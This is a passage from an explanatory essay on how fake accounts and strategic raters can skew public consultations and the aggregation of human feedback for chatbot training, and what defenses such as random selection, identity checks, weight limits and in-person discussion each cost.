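Fake accounts can also change a ranking by overall agreement. Before they joined, s2 led s3 by only ten votes, so 11 accounts could have reversed their order, though putting s2 ahead of s1 would have taken 61. An attacker's influence on overall agreement grows with the number of accounts, whereas under the product even a small group can veto a statement once the software identifies it as a group.

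The same veto also protects real minorities. Suppose the 50 were blind people, and s2 and s3 would make the chatbot unusable for them. Their votes could be identical to those of the fake accounts, and the product would then be working as its designers intended. No rule that uses only votes can treat the two cases differently. Such a rule either gives small groups a veto, which an attacker could get by using fake accounts, or lets the majority outvote both the blind participants and the attacker. To protect the blind participants without giving the attacker a veto, an organizer needs to know something about who is voting.

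### Strategic feedback in training

Raters who compare a chatbot's answers can also try to steer it. Existing methods of combining their feedback largely assume honesty, according to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026). In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) worked out what would be lost by making honesty each rater's best choice. In their model, each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and the weights differ between raters. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect a better result by answering according to false weights, whatever the other raters report.

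In an example based on one of theirs, two raters judge two answers. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 of warmth, while answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first rater | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the second rater | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
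| Total if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A method that maximizes the total chooses A if both raters are honest. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her reported value for A falls to zero and B wins. She gains 0.25, and the second rater loses 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average value, or 1 percent with 100 raters. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two answers. That rater may want something worthless to the other 99, and those two answers may be worthless to everyone.

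They avoid this result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the chatbot's behavior independently, for example by making it more detailed without making it less warm. This assumption is false if A and B are the only possible answers. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the behavior that does best on a cautious estimate of those medians. Raters can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates contain errors, but the limit on this gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons.

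The method approaches the best average value as raters and comparisons increase, but the proof relies on the median being close to the average. The two are far apart in the example of the 100 students and the college grant. Mentioning the grant scores higher on average because 20 students badly need it, but leaving it out scores higher by the median because the other 80 slightly prefer that. Protecting against exaggeration can therefore disadvantage people who really do have more at stake.

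The guarantee also covers only one rater acting alone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists resistance to strategic coalitions among the unsolved problems for voting rules that a computer learns from data. A median still limits the damage from a few fake raters. If 50 accounts join 1,000 people and all report the same extreme weight, the median moves 25 places along the ordered list of weights, which changes its value little unless few people's weights lie near the middle.

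Payments are another way to encourage honesty. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts a scheme that charges people for the cost their reports impose on others. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. In a public consultation, payments would also give rich participants more influence.

### What each defense gives up

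| Defense | Threat it addresses best | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Organized turnout | Most people cannot take part, however much they care |
| Identity checks | Invented participants | People without documents, or who would speak only anonymously, stay away |
| Limits on a group's weight | Small manufactured groups | Small real minorities lose protection |
| Discussion in person | AI-controlled accounts | People who cannot travel or take time off are left out |

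**Random selection.** Suppose 500 activists live in a city of a million. If an open consultation attracts them and 1,000 other people, they make up a third of the participants. If the organizer instead invites 20,000 residents at random and one in twenty accepts, only about ten activists will receive an invitation. Even if all ten accept, they will be about 1 percent of the panel. An organizer can recover some openness by letting anyone propose statements while only the panel votes, though attackers could still flood the process with proposals.

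**Identity checks.** Checking that a name belongs to a real person would not have stopped the FCC campaign, which used real people's names. The organizer has to confirm that each person agreed to take part and took part only once. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* says that most research platforms ask for little proof that a participant is human. Stricter enrollment seems to help, since Zhang and colleagues found that platforms with low failure rates, such as Prolific, had procedures that would make it hard to enter many agents at once. But these checks cannot stop real people from misreporting their views or following an organization's instructions.

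**Limits on weight.** An organizer could ignore any group with less than a tenth of the participants. The attacker in the two-group example would then need 112 accounts instead of 50, but a real minority of 50 would lose its veto. A gentler limit is to raise each group's rate of agreement to the power of its share of the participants, which gives larger groups more weight. The attack would still move s1 from last to first, with 0.59 against 0.56 for s2 and 0.53 for s3. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should decide how much weight each group of stakeholders gets, but fake accounts could vote on that too in an open online ballot.

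Holding discussions in person makes capture harder, because AI-controlled accounts cannot attend and an organization that wants 50 seats has to find 50 people willing to give up a weekend. Deliberative Polls also select participants at random, so the organization cannot choose who gets a seat. Participants can still misreport their views and, as in the example of the school bills, exploit the order of discussion.

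Open discussion online may only slow capture, because false participants need time to win people's trust. It may also make the damage harder to repair. Suppose 1,000 real people favor a principle by 540 to 460. If fifty fake accounts only vote against it, the principle still wins by 540 to 510. If each fake account also persuades one supporter to switch sides, the principle loses by 560 to 490. Even if the organizer then found the fake accounts and deleted their votes, the principle would still lose, by 510 to 490.
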